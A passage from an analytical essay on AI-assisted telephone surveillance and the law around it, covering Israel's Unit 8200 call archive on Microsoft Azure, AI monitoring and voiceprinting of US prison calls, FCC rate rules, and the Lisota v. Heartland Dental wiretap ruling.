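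A supplier's refusal can delay a use that Congress has not forbidden, or make it more expensive. But the refusal applies only to that supplier's products, and the next contract can remove it. It would hardly matter for plain transcription, since the NSA could run Whisper or Parakeet on its own computers without a supplier's permission.

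## Israel's Unit 8200 and the Palestinian call archive on Microsoft's cloud

Unit 8200 is the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, roughly equivalent to the NSA. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' telephone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service. The unit was recording a whole population under military control, and the rule that eventually hindered it was a clause in Microsoft's contract.

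+972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* cites interviews with 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources and internal Microsoft documents that the Guardian obtained. The documents are good evidence of the business relationship and the amount of data, but the account of what the army did with the calls rests mainly on unnamed intelligence officers.

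### A million calls an hour

The idea dates from 2015, when Palestinians, many of them teenagers unknown to the security services, carried out a wave of stabbings. Yossi Sariel, then an intelligence officer in the army's Central Command, responded by "tracking everyone, all the time", according to an officer who served under him. Sariel took over Unit 8200 in 2021 and met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that November. Engineers from both sides then built a separate area within Azure for the unit. The unit's own servers had held the calls of tens of thousands of people it considered suspects. Azure had enough room for the calls of millions, which the unit had been storing there since 2022, according to Arab News' *Israel’s Unit 8200 used Microsoft cloud* (2025).

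Several Israeli sources said the goal was to store "a million calls an hour". At that rate around the clock, the total would be more than four calls a day for every resident of Gaza and the West Bank, including children, so the figure is probably a target or the rate in a busy hour rather than an average.

By July 2025, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, with smaller amounts in Ireland and Israel. Dozens of army units bought Microsoft's cloud services, and the documents do not show how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200. +972 Magazine gives no retention period, but its figures allow a rough estimate of how many calls the Dutch servers could hold. If the data was all audio and calls lasted four minutes:

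time to fill the servers = hours of audio / (1,000,000 × 4/60)

| Sound quality | Audio in 11,500 terabytes | Time to fill at a million calls an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 128 kilobits a second | 200 million hours | 4 months |
| 64 kilobits a second (traditional telephone line) | 400 million hours | 8 months |
| 8 kilobits a second (heavily compressed) | 3.2 billion hours | 5.5 years |

The reporters' own conversion, 200 million hours, matches the first row. The servers would have filled more slowly if the unit stored fewer calls, and faster if other army data took up part of the space. Even a few weeks of storage lets an analyst go back to calls a person made before becoming a suspect, which an ordinary wiretap does not allow. Transcribing 200 million hours at ten cents an hour would cost $20 million. Microsoft expected the partnership to bring in hundreds of millions over five years.

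### From stored calls to arrests and airstrikes

Three intelligence sources said that the army had used the archive to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza. Globes' *Israel uses Microsoft Azure to spy on Palestinians* (2025) reports that the army monitored conversations near a potential target before attacking. In the West Bank, the archive often provided grounds for arrests, and sources said the army also used it to blackmail people and to justify killings afterward. An officer who had served there said that when the army wanted to arrest someone but lacked a good enough reason, the archive was "where they find the excuse".

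Other sources insisted that the project had saved Israeli lives. One officer found it reassuring that the system would pick up a caller who said he wanted to become a martyr. A system that records everyone may well catch some attackers whom no one suspected, but the sources gave no count of attacks prevented or people wrongly arrested. Palestinians also use the word "martyr" for relatives killed in the conflict, so a keyword search for it would flag many grieving families.

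An earlier +972 Magazine investigation, *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* (March 2025), describes the search tools. Unit 8200 was already using small language models to transcribe spoken Arabic, translate it into Hebrew and search it for keywords. One model looked for words that suggested "troublemaking", and the army used others to predict who might throw stones at soldiers during a raid. Commanders who knew no Arabic could read the translations and choose people to arrest without asking the unit's linguists. One source said that sometimes a division commander simply wanted 100 arrests a month.

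Such a quota changes how much the error rates matter. A police force that needs a conviction has some reason to check a doubtful transcript against the recording. In the West Bank, the sources said, a vague suspicion is often enough for administrative detention, which lasts six months, can be extended, and requires no charge or trial. The evidence is secret, so the detainee cannot point out that the software transcribed his words incorrectly. Intelligence sources considered accuracy a less pressing problem there than the number of arrests the tools made possible.

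### A language model trained on private calls

The same investigation revealed that Unit 8200 was building its own large language model. The project's existence is well established, because the officer who said he led it, Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, had described it in a public lecture in 2024. Commercial models handled formal Arabic but not the spoken dialects, so his team tried to gather all the Arabic data Israel had ever had. One source put the training data at 100 billion words, obtained partly through surveillance. If a four-minute call contains 800 words, that would equal the text of 125 million calls, or about five days of recording at a million calls an hour.

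OpenAI turned down the unit's request for direct access to its model, but the army later bought OpenAI's technology through Azure and used it. Experts from Israeli and American technology companies joined the project as reservists after the Hamas attack of October 2023.

Training a model gives an agency a reason to keep calls it would otherwise have no use for. A security source gave the example of someone calling to say they are waiting outside the school. The call has no intelligence value, but the source called it "gold" for the model, because the internet has very little transcribed conversation in spoken Arabic. Under the American duty of minimisation, an agent who heard that call would be expected to stop listening. If the army deleted the recording after training, the model would still exist.

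Ori Goshen, whose company AI21 Labs had employees working on the project as reservists, said officers would be able to ask such a model whether two people had ever met, but conceded that the answers often make no sense. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch objected that the army was taking personal conversations from people who were not suspected of anything to build a tool that might later cast suspicion on them. The model was still in training in late 2024, and the sources did not know whether the army had started using it. The army declined to answer specific questions, saying only that professionals oversaw its tools to ensure "maximum accuracy".

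### What Microsoft denied and what it found

In May 2025, before the archive became public, Microsoft (2025) said that an internal review and an outside firm had found no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza or that Israel's Defense Ministry had broken the company's terms. When the August report appeared, Microsoft said that it had not known of any surveillance of civilians, that its work with Unit 8200 concerned cybersecurity, and that Nadella had attended the 2021 meeting for only ten minutes.

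The army first replied that its agreements with companies were legally supervised and that it followed international law. After publication, it denied that Microsoft had ever helped it store or process data. That denial is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's May statement that the company provided the ministry with cloud services and AI, including translation.

Microsoft then hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the review had found evidence supporting "elements" of the Guardian's reporting, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services (Smith, 2025, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*). Microsoft had therefore disabled certain subscriptions to specific cloud storage and AI services, but Smith did not list them.

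AP's *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* (2025) reported that the review had found Microsoft's products were helping to carry out mass surveillance. Smith's wording was more cautious, and probably had to be, because the investigators looked at Microsoft's invoices, emails and internal documents but never opened the ministry's files. They could not have confirmed whose voices were in those files.

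Unit 8200 lost large-scale data processing and AI analysis tools, according to Israel Hayom (2025), but Microsoft remained a key supplier to the army. The protest group No Azure for Apartheid, quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025), called the decision unprecedented but complained that it affected "only one unit" and left most of the military contract in place.

### Where the recordings went

Most of the archive may have been moved before Microsoft acted. According to Ynet's *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says*, up to 8,000 terabytes of data was held in a Dutch data centre until it was hastily moved after the August report. Sources thought it was going to Amazon's cloud, but neither Amazon nor the army commented. Microsoft's final account, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, adds only that press reports said the ministry planned to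 use a competitor. The recordings' current location is not publicly known.

In December 2025 the campaign group Eko filed a legal complaint asking Ireland's Data Protection Commission to investigate the move. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Helped Israel Hide Illegal Tracking, Activists Say* (2025) reported that the complaint cited Microsoft employees who alleged that the company had helped remove evidence from European data centres. Microsoft disputes this, saying that customers control their own data and that this customer moved its data in August, according to Particle News.

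The Irish Council for Civil Liberties filed its own complaint and attached internal Microsoft files. It acts for Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank and for people in the EU who often communicate with them, according to The Irish Times (2025). The council argues that Microsoft's Irish company facilitated the killing of civilians and that its data processing still enables mass surveillance (Law Society of Ireland, *ICCL files Gaza complaint against Microsoft*, 2025). Ireland's Data Protection Commission has the lead because Microsoft's European headquarters are in Ireland, and it told AFP (2025) that it was assessing the matter.

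A year later there was still no public ruling. On 7 December 2026, Eko and a Dutch group, the Rights Forum, asked the Dutch regulator to act as well, according to Novara Media's *Microsoft Hosts Israeli App Used to Enforce Apartheid Against Palestinians* (2026). Their request concerns Al Munasseq, an app through which Palestinians apply for travel and work permits, not the call archive. Microsoft promised to answer any questions from regulators, and the Israeli agency that runs the app called it "entirely voluntary".

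### Four bodies of law, and no order to stop

Israel's Wiretap Law of 1979 makes secret listening a crime, but it lets a minister authorise interception for national security without a judge's approval. The law probably does not protect two Palestinians talking to each other in Nablus. Israel governs Palestinians in the West Bank largely through the orders of a military commander. Unit 8200 belongs to the same army, so an order restricting the unit would have been the army restricting itself. Israel ended its military government in Gaza in 2005, so such orders offered people there even less protection.

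International humanitarian law, which governs war and occupation, restricts some uses of the archive more clearly than the recording itself. The Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 requires an occupying power to respect people's persons and family rights, but it also allows necessary "measures of control and security" and has no article on interception. It forbids coercing people to obtain information, which would cover blackmail with a recorded secret. Human rights treaties prohibit arbitrary interference with private communications. Israel denies that these treaties bind it in the occupied territories, although the International Court of Justice advised in 2004 that they do. The European Court of Human Rights requires safeguards for bulk interception, but they do not apply to Israel because it is not a party to the European Convention.

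Human Rights Watch (2025) makes the graver charge that Israel's surveillance has been instrumental in the crimes against humanity of apartheid and persecution. Israel rejects such accusations. Even if a court accepted them, it would be judging individuals or the state, long after the calls were recorded. International law mostly addresses states, so whether the cloud company shares the blame is a separate question. *When Data Retention Kills Civilians* (Katsoni, 2026) examines when a private company can itself be responsible for storing data that a state misuses.

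European data law was the most promising of the four. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers the work of a company's European offices wherever the people concerned live, so a woman in Hebron can complain about calls stored on a server in the Netherlands, but she first has to know that hers are there. Cloud companies also normally count as "processors", which act on a customer's instructions and have fewer duties than the customer. Here the customer was a foreign army, which a regulator in Dublin can hardly inspect.

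In 2022 Israel's Justice Ministry warned in an internal opinion that French and German laws on human rights in supply chains might lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel, and that the Netherlands was working on a similar law. Unit 8200 still went ahead with storing the call archive on Microsoft's cloud.

### Terms of service as a limit on surveillance

Microsoft's terms were therefore the only rules known to have been enforced against the archive. They prohibit using the company's services for mass surveillance of civilians of any nationality, which is broader than the warrant proposals for Section 702. Microsoft did not need a court's permission to act, and it did so 50 days after the Guardian's report.

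Microsoft's suspension did much less than a wiretap law is supposed to do. The company stopped providing a place to store and process recordings, but the army remained free to keep making them. Microsoft did not order the recordings deleted or notify anyone whose calls were among them. It discussed the suspension with the ministry and let the ministry argue that it had complied with the terms, but the Palestinians had no chance to be heard.

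The ban had also failed for about three years before it worked, partly because Microsoft promises not to look at its customers' files. Hospitals and banks rely on that promise too. A supplier that searched every file for signs of surveillance would itself be reading private material on a huge scale. In its May statement, the company also said it could not see what customers did with its software on their own machines or on other companies' clouds. Smith admitted that the reporters' sources had information Microsoft could not access.

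Microsoft could tell a good deal about how the ministry used its cloud without opening a file. Its records showed how much storage the ministry used, in which country, and which AI services it had bought, and its engineers had worked with Unit 8200 daily. An intelligence source said that staff at the Israeli subsidiary knew the unit had run out of space for audio files, and that "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out". The company could have asked what the audio was. IHRB's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* reports that headquarters did not have all the information. Several managers in the Israeli subsidiary's government division left in 2026, according to JNS.

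Microsoft's final report, which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2026) dates to 4 June, partly addresses this. The company is tightening its checks before it signs national security contracts and reviewing how it oversees employees with foreign security clearances, and it has given staff an anonymous way to report misuse. The clearances matter because an employee sworn to secrecy by a customer may be unable to tell headquarters that the customer is breaking the terms. The Decoder criticised the report for leaving out the staff departures and noted that nobody had examined the stored data. Without that, the new checks still depend on what customers and employees choose to disclose.

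Better checks would not help if the army could do without Microsoft. Some sources said the archive was too big for the army's own servers, but another, who was familiar with the project, said buying servers and processors would have cost significantly less than moving the data to Microsoft.

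## Prison telephones: every call analysed

Prisons and jails in the United States record almost every call made by the people held in them. Unlike Unit 8200, they disclose this, using a recorded message at the start of the call to warn both people that staff may monitor and record it. The legality of the recording and any later analysis depends largely on that warning.

Each prison system or county jail signs a contract with one telephone operator, often Securus or ViaPath (formerly Global Tel*Link, or GTL), so prisoners cannot choose their own. The operator installs the telephones, charges for the calls and stores the recordings. To make a call, a prisoner enters a personal identification number (PIN), and the operator files the recording under that number.

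Until recently, staff listened to very few of the calls they recorded. LEO Technologies (also called LeoTech), a Texas vendor, says that under 3% of calls are reviewed. The company has an interest in quoting a low figure, but this one is consistent with the cost of paying people to listen. Software can now analyse every call, and vendors are competing hard to sell it. TRULEO offers sheriffs free analysis of "100% of communications". The sheriff's office in New Orleans plans to use AI to monitor its jail's calls, according to WRNO's *OPSO To Use AI System At Jail To Monitor Inmates' Communications* (2026).

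The federal prison system is the largest known buyer. Correctional News' *Federal Bureau of Prisons Selects Leo Technologies for 5-Year, $106 Million Contract* describes a deal to transcribe, translate and search communications. The bureau has 120 institutions, so the contract averages about $177,000 a year for each.

### From keywords to voices

LEO's main product, Verus, copies calls from the operator's system and transcribes them with Amazon's speech recognition service. It then searches the text for words on a list of slang and other suspicious terms, suggests similar words and misspellings, and alerts investigators, according to LeoTech's *Verus AI*. The company also places its own investigators inside some agencies to add local slang to the list. Another feature looks up the person who received the call in CLEAR, a Thomson Reuters database of personal records, so a woman who answers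 a call from her brother may become the subject of a background search.

Verus Voice AI, which LEO launched in July 2026, analyses callers' voices instead of their words. Prisoners lend, sell and steal PINs, and some force others to hand them over, so the name on a recording may be wrong. The software builds a voiceprint for each speaker over many calls and alerts staff when the voice doesn't seem to belong to the PIN's owner. According to Correctional News' *LEO Technologies Launches Verus Voice AI Tool to Detect PIN Abuse* (2026), which is based on the company's press release, qualified staff must review each finding before anyone acts on it.

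The company's product page advertises much broader uses. As Stan (2026) points out in *New AI listens to every prison call to identify speakers*, an agency can submit a recording of anybody's voice and "instantly search for matches across all conversations". LEO also offers to identify people "even when they don't want to be identified" and to match voices across agencies.

The two descriptions can both be true, because human review limits what staff do with a match but not whose voice they may search for. Checking a caller's voice against a PIN is speaker verification, which compares one claimed speaker with one known account. Staff can also upload a voice sample, even from someone who has never been in prison, and search everybody's calls for it, which produces false matches at scale.

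Even the PIN check can lead to false accusations. When the software fails to recognise the rightful owner of a PIN, which counts as a miss in a NIST test, it alerts the prison that somebody else is using the account. At a miss rate of 5%, a prison with 2,000 calls a day would get about 100 such alerts. A heavy cold, a noisy corridor or an old voiceprint could cause a miss.

A wrong alert could affect a prisoner's discipline record or housing, or lead to a criminal investigation, as Biometric Update's *LEO Technologies extends prison surveillance from calls to voices, faces, and behavior* notes. The prisoner would have less chance to contest it than a defendant in court. In *Superintendent v. Hill* (1985), the Supreme Court held that a prison board needs only "some evidence" to take away time earned towards early release. A board might well decide that a voice match meets that standard, so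 it matters a great deal whether a human reviewer checks the match by playing the call beside an older recording or merely confirms that the software raised an alert.

### Voiceprints of prisoners and their families

Voice recognition in prisons is older than Verus. Biometric Update's *GTL adds voice biometrics to inmate telephone platforms* describes GTL's Voice IQ, which stored a voiceprint for each prisoner and checked the speaker against it throughout a call to catch anyone who passed the telephone to a friend. GTL and Securus spent years suing each other over a voice-recognition patent. In one of its patents, according to EFF, GTL suggests using voice matching to cut off callers the prison has not authorised.

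In 2019 The Intercept and The Appeal reported, in *Prisons Across the United States Are Quietly Building Databases*, that prison authorities had enrolled hundreds of thousands of prisoners in voice databases. New York's system also analysed the voices of people outside prison to find those who regularly spoke to more than one prisoner. This could flag a parent with two sons in prison as well as someone carrying messages for a gang.

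Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) now wants a similar system for people in immigration detention, which is civil and needs no criminal charge. *ICE seeks voice biometrics to identify detainees, outside callers* (Kimery, 2026) reported on the agency's request to vendors in October. According to *ICE Plans AI Spy Tools Targeting Detainees* (Manríquez, 2026), ICE wants to build voice profiles from millions of calls it has already recorded, including the voices of people who answered them. When a vendor asked how long ICE would keep the profiles, the agency replied that it had not specified a period. This is still market research, and ICE may never buy the system. But the plan would put old recordings to a new use, since many of those callers heard their warning years before anyone proposed making voiceprints from the calls.

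### Securus's model

MIT Technology Review reported in December 2025 that Securus had begun building AI tools in 2023 and had trained one model on seven years of archived calls from Texas prisons. The company was developing other models for particular states and counties. The models examine calls, video calls, messages and emails, and flag some for human agents, who decide what to do. Securus's president, Kevin Elder, said the aim was to detect "when crimes are being thought about or contemplated", a remark Scripps News also reported. The company had been piloting the tools for about a year but would not say where.

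Elder told the magazine that monitoring had disrupted human trafficking and gang activity, but Securus gave the magazine no example of a case that the new models had uncovered. Such predictions are also hard to test, because if a model flags a conversation and staff move the prisoner to another wing, nobody learns whether he would have committed the crime. Securus could still test its model on old recordings whose outcomes are known, and publish how many innocent conversations it flagged for each real plot.

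### The sellers' evidence

Most of the available figures on the benefits of these systems come from the companies that sell them.

| Claim | Who makes it | What an outsider would need to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Verus has processed over a billion calls and transcribed 4.2 billion minutes | LeoTech | The number of alerts, and how many were wrong |
| It has produced over 33,000 "notable incidents" | LeoTech | A definition of "notable", and the outcomes |
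| It prevented dozens of suicide attempts in two years | Company officials | The calls, and what staff did after each alert |
| It played a "critical role" in two well-known criminal investigations | LeoTech | What police learned from Verus that they did not already know |

If the first two rows are right, Verus produces about one notable incident for every 30,000 calls. This rate leaves out false alerts and the crimes the software missed, so it doesn't measure accuracy. The number of minutes transcribed measures only the system's size.

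The suicide claim appears in *US prisons and jails using AI to mass-monitor millions of inmate calls*, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's summary of a press report. The same report describes a prisoner who allegedly threatened on a call to kill his judge and prosecutor. LEO supplied a partial transcript, which is better evidence than a total because others can read it, though a company will naturally choose its best example. Launch coverage of Verus Voice AI quotes an executive calling earlier tools "too expensive and too unreliable", but gives no error rate for Verus.

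In independent tests, transcription software made more mistakes with African American speakers, who are heavily overrepresented in American prisons, and with slang, which Verus is used to find. The tests covered other systems and recordings, so they don't provide an error rate for Verus.

### The security case

Even without reliable figures, prisons have a stronger case for monitoring calls than almost anyone else. Prisoners have used telephones to arrange drug deliveries, threaten witnesses and order killings. Staff cannot listen to more than a sample, and LEO says correctional staffing is at its lowest in 20 years. If a prisoner tells his mother that he cannot go on, software may flag the call in time for him to get help that night. Voice checks might also protect weaker prisoners, who can lose their telephone time when stronger ones take their PINs.

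Critics reply that most of the people on these calls pose no such danger. Jails hold many people who are awaiting trial, some only because they cannot afford bail, and the person at the other end is usually a relative. Prisoners know they are being recorded, so those planning a serious crime have good reason to speak in code or use a smuggled mobile, whose calls neither Verus nor Securus can monitor. The software may therefore gather most of its information about people who have nothing to hide. But criminals do incriminate themselves on recorded lines, and prosecutors regularly play such calls to juries.

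The security argument supports checking whether a prisoner is using his own PIN, and perhaps searching calls for signs that he is suicidal. It is a much weaker reason to keep his mother's voiceprint after his release, or to let an agency with no role in running the prison search for her voice. Security also doesn't require a vendor to use the calls to develop products for other customers.

### Why wiretap law permits the recording

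Under federal law, only one participant in a call has to consent to monitoring. A prisoner usually learns about monitoring from a handbook or form as well as the recorded message, and if he keeps talking, most courts treat that as consent. The federal appeals court in New York took this view in *United States v. Amen* (1987).

Not every judge finds that convincing. In *United States v. Feekes* (1989), Judge Richard Posner of the appeals court in Chicago observed that taking a risk is not the same as consenting to it. Otherwise, he reasoned, anyone who knows that the police sometimes tap telephones would consent to a tap by making a call. A prisoner is in a worse position, because his only unmonitored calls are to lawyers.

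But the court in *Feekes* upheld the recording under another exception in the Wiretap Act, which does not depend on consent. The Act's definition of an intercepting device excludes telephone equipment used "by an investigative or law enforcement officer in the ordinary course of his duties". Prisons routinely record every call, which would be extraordinary for a city police force. A prison that monitors its lines more thoroughly can therefore more easily call the practice ordinary.

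The exception for law enforcement officers fits vendors less well. The Act defines such an officer as a government officer with power to investigate or make arrests for certain crimes, and an analyst employed by LEO is probably not one. LEO can argue that it acts for the prison, that the prisoner consented, or that Verus mostly analyses finished recordings, which the Justice Department does not consider interception. A vendor whose software analyses live calls can use only the first two arguments.

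### How far the warning reaches

Under federal law, the prisoner's consent to recording is enough. In states that require everyone on the call to consent, the person outside normally also hears the message that the call is being recorded and can hang up. But someone who joins partway through, such as a child whose grandmother hands over the telephone, may never hear it. Some of these states have a special rule for prisons. Pennsylvania's statute lets prisons record calls without relying on consent, provided they give notice.

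Hanging up means not speaking to a husband or a son. Bianca Tylek of Worth Rises, a group that campaigns against the prison industry, called this "coercive consent" in the MIT Technology Review report. She also objected that the companies charge people for the calls while collecting their data. Her moral objection is a good one, but courts have generally not treated the pressure to stay on the line as invalidating consent under the Wiretap Act.

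An ordinary listener would hardly take a warning about monitoring and recording to include a voiceprint, a permanent template of her voice. But making a voiceprint from a lawful recording probably does not breach the Act, because the federal definition of "contents" leaves out the speakers' identity. A claim is more promising under the biometric laws of a few states, which require their own form of consent.

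Training a commercial model on the calls relies on an even broader reading of consent. According to Prison Phone Justice's *An AI Model From Securus Aims to Expand Phone Call Monitoring*, prisoners know their calls are recorded but probably don't know the recordings are used for training. A lawyer for the callers could argue that consent to recording for security does not cover product development, citing *Watkins v. L.M. Berry* (1983), in which an appeals court held that an employee who agreed to let her employer monitor sales calls had not agreed to monitoring of her personal calls.

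Securus has a fairly strong answer under wiretap law. The dispute in *Watkins* was about which calls the employer could listen to, whereas a prison warning covers the whole call. The Act also does not generally restrict what a private company does with a lawful recording, so callers would probably need some other ground, such as a contract or a state privacy law. Pennsylvania's statute could help them, because it allows prisons to divulge recorded calls only for the orderly running of the prison, under a court order, or for investigating or prosecuting a crime. Giving a vendor recordings to improve a product for other customers would not easily fit any of these exceptions.

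Other agencies can usually get the recordings too. In *United States v. Hammond* (2002), a federal appeals court held that the FBI could use calls that a prison had recorded lawfully under these exceptions. New York's highest court went further in *People v. Diaz* (2019). A New York City jail had warned a man awaiting trial about monitoring and recording, but had not told him that it would pass his calls to prosecutors. The majority held that he had no reasonable expectation of privacy after the warning, so the jail could share the calls without a warrant. Judge Wilson, dissenting, thought that expecting guards to listen for security reasons was different from agreeing to let the prosecution collect evidence.

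Each court was considering one person's calls in one criminal case. Software lets an agency search all the calls of everyone in a jail, including people it has never suspected. The Houston police chief said in a testimonial for LeoTech that his force had used Verus since August 2020 and was working "in near real time" with agencies at every level of government. LEO also advertises AI agents that search transcripts together with arrest records, social media and bodycam footage. Under the reasoning in *Diaz*, the warning would probably cover these searches too, since it removes the caller's expectation of privacy however the recording is later used. A court could distinguish a request for a named defendant's calls from a search for anyone who sounds suspicious, but neither decision requires it to.

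### Calls to lawyers

Calls to lawyers are supposed to be exempt. An operator normally keeps a list of lawyers' numbers and does not record calls to them, but this works only if the list is complete. A lawyer who has changed mobile numbers or just taken on a case in another county may not be on it.

In 2015 The Intercept obtained leaked records of more than 70 million Securus calls and found at least 14,000 recorded conversations between prisoners and lawyers. Securus said it had found no evidence that calls were recorded without the knowledge and consent of those involved. The company was presumably relying on the warning that calls are recorded, an argument some courts have accepted. In *United States v. Hatcher* (2003), an appeals court held that clients and lawyers who knew about a prison's recording device had lost the privilege that normally keeps their conversations confidential, just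 as they would have if an outsider had been present.

California gives these calls more protection. Its penal code makes it a felony to record a conversation between a person in custody and his lawyer without everyone's permission. Former prisoners and a lawyer sued Securus under that law over calls from jails in the San Diego area, and the company settled. Elsewhere, if a lawyer's number was left off the list by mistake, the prisoner may find it hard to prove that anybody recorded the call intentionally, as the federal offence requires.

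AI analysis makes it more damaging to record a prisoner's call with a lawyer by mistake. When staff reviewed under 3% of calls, such a recording would usually go unheard. Software transcribes every call, and a client telling his lawyer what happened on the night of a shooting will use exactly the words that set off an alert. Screening transcripts for signs of legal advice and sealing those calls would help, but a program would have to process the privileged conversation to recognise it.

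### Who pays for the monitoring

For years families largely paid for this monitoring through the price of their calls. The Martha Wright-Reed Act, which became law in January 2023, directed the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to make prison call charges fair. In 2024 the FCC capped the price of calls from prisons at six cents a minute and excluded most surveillance costs when calculating the cap. It also banned site commissions, the payments that operators make to prisons and sheriffs in return for contracts.

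The dispute is partly about what a telephone service includes. The Act tells the FCC to consider the cost of safety and security measures "necessary" to provide the service. Louisiana's lawyer, speaking for states and sheriffs in court, argued that this meant all the measures required, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Urges Court to Pause Prison Phone Case as Agency Changes Rules*. DARE, a group representing prisoners and their families, defended the FCC's "used and useful" test, under which customers pay only for what helps to provide the service (DARE, 2025). A call can go through without software that compares the voice with a million others, but a sheriff who cannot monitor calls might allow fewer of them.

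The FCC changed course in 2025 under new leadership. In June it postponed the 2024 rules for two years (Bertram, 2025, *FCC postpones its groundbreaking 2024 rules*). In October it adopted new caps, saying the old approach had created "unacceptable risks to safety and security" and made calls less available. The new caps include all the safety and security expenses that operators report (FCC, 2025). According to Prison Phone Justice, these cover biometric services, recording and monitoring.

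The FCC also added two cents a minute for the prisons' own costs, or 30 cents on a 15-minute call. Prison Policy Initiative's *Bowing to pressure from jails and companies, FCC raises phone rate caps* objects that neither the companies nor the FCC published data to support their claims about the effects of the 2024 rules. Some of the new caps are nearly twice as high as the old ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Securus, Pay Tel Looking to Drop Legal Challenge to Prison Phone Rates* (2026). Since the caps reflect the costs operators report, heavier spending on AI could raise the charges in a later round. One operator's spending would have little effect on an industry-wide calculation, but most of the large operators are buying or building the same kind of software.

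In October 2026 the federal appeals court in Boston upheld most of the 2024 order, including the FCC's power to ban site commissions, according to UCC Media Justice (2026), an advocacy group that had supported the order in court. The ruling did not bring back the lower caps, because the FCC had already replaced them. The court left the question of how much callers must pay for surveillance to a separate challenge to the 2025 order, which it expects to hear in 2027.

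## RingCentral: when a telephone company's own AI listens

People who talk to a prisoner on the phone hear a warning, but Megan Lisota says nobody told her that software was analysing her calls to her dental clinic, part of a chain called Tru Family Dental. She called several times over two years, gave her name and asked about appointments.

The chain had handed its administration and some of its calls to Heartland Dental, which runs the business side of clinics and is affiliated with more than 1,700 practices, according to Busch in *U.S. judge dismisses lawsuit against DSO*. Heartland had put the practices' telephones on one system from RingCentral, a telephone company that carries calls over the internet and also supplies its own AI. During a call, RingCentral's software transcribes the conversation live and analyses the speakers' tone, and it can also write a summary. Heartland used it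 to sort callers and to spot missed chances to book a visit. Patients who had not been booked went into a queue, and a Heartland agent typically rang them back within ten minutes.

On 3 July 2025, according to LexBlog, Lisota sued Heartland and RingCentral, but not the dentist, under the federal Wiretap Act. *Judge dismisses AI lawsuit against Heartland Dental*, in Becker's Dental, reports that she wanted to represent everyone in the United States whose calls to or from Heartland or its clinics RingCentral had processed. The Act allows damages of $10,000 per person without proof of financial loss, so even 100 callers per practice would have put $1.7 billion at stake.

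The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois dismissed Lisota's claim in *Lisota v. Heartland Dental, LLC* (2026) on 13 January 2026. When deciding whether to dismiss a claim, a judge accepts the plaintiff's account as true and asks whether the alleged conduct would break the law. Judge Lindsay Jenkins therefore assumed that RingCentral had listened to Lisota's calls without her knowledge, and still found no violation.

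### Why secret listening was an injury

Lisota first had to show standing, meaning a real injury that a federal court could remedy. An invasion of privacy can qualify even without financial loss if it closely resembles a harm that American courts have traditionally recognised.

Judge Jenkins considered two old privacy wrongs. One, giving publicity to somebody's private life, did not fit because RingCentral had not told the public anything. An appeals court had already ruled that a debt collector did not publicise a woman's debt by passing her details to a company that printed and mailed its letters. The judge thought RingCentral was "little more than a ministerial intermediary" of the same kind. Using the calls to improve its products did not change this, since the information stayed inside the company.

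The other wrong is intrusion upon seclusion, of which wiretapping is a textbook example. Lisota's description of RingCentral as an "unannounced listener" was enough, because her injury had to resemble intrusion only in kind, whether or not she could have won a case for intrusion itself. The judge also thought it reasonable to infer that the system had processed all the clinic's calls, including Lisota's, and did not require her to show that any person at RingCentral had heard them.

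Not every claim about AI gets this far. In July 2026 a federal court in California dismissed *Thele v. Google*, about the Gemini AI features in Gmail and other Google services, for lack of standing. According to Bleicher and Landis (2026), in *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply*, the plaintiffs said Gemini could reach sensitive information but did not identify any that it had reached. The plaintiffs have since amended their complaint. Transcribing a live telephone call is much closer to a traditional wiretap than being able to read an email is.

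### How listening stops being interception

Lisota lost because of how the Wiretap Act defines a "device". Interception requires one, and 18 U.S.C. 2510(5)(a)(ii) excludes telephone equipment that a communications provider is using in the ordinary course of its business. If RingCentral used its software that way, it did not intercept Lisota's calls, and Heartland did not procure an interception.

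The software can therefore capture every word of a conversation without "intercepting" it. This protects an operator better than consent, which does not count if the purpose was to commit a crime or a tort. Plaintiffs now use this condition. In *Chamberlain v. Granola*, a case about a meeting assistant that other participants cannot see, the plaintiff argues that breaking California's privacy law cancels the customer's consent. Lisota alleged a breach of the federal health-privacy law, which might have cancelled consent in the same way, but the allegation could not help her against the ordinary-course exception because that exception has no such condition.

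The exception covers providers of a communication service. Lisota did not dispute that RingCentral was one, and had herself compared it to a traditional telephone company. Cahoy, a lawyer who defends technology companies, writes that the parties agreed that "the AI tool" qualified, but in the opinion RingCentral qualifies, as the company supplying the telephone service. A vendor that only transcribes calls carried by another company would have to argue that it qualifies. Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) describes a California case in which federal wiretap claims against the note-taking company Otter.AI are going ahead.

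The exception applies to a "telephone or telegraph instrument, equipment or facility, or any component thereof", but the court did not discuss in its January opinion whether speech-recognition software is telephone equipment. It may well be if it runs as part of the telephone system, though a plaintiff could argue that a language model on a separate server is not.

### Two tests from California

Congress did not define "ordinary course of its business". Most of the decisions Judge Jenkins relied on came from one federal district court in northern California, whose judges had disagreed about what the phrase means.

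In September 2013, in *In re Google Inc. Gmail Litigation*, Judge Lucy Koh considered a complaint that Google scanned emails to choose advertisements and build profiles of the people who wrote them. She read the exception narrowly, requiring "some nexus" between the need to intercept and the provider's ability to supply its service. The interception had to help deliver email or be incidental to delivering it. The plaintiffs alleged that Google scanned for advertising separately from its spam and virus filters, and she let their claim proceed.

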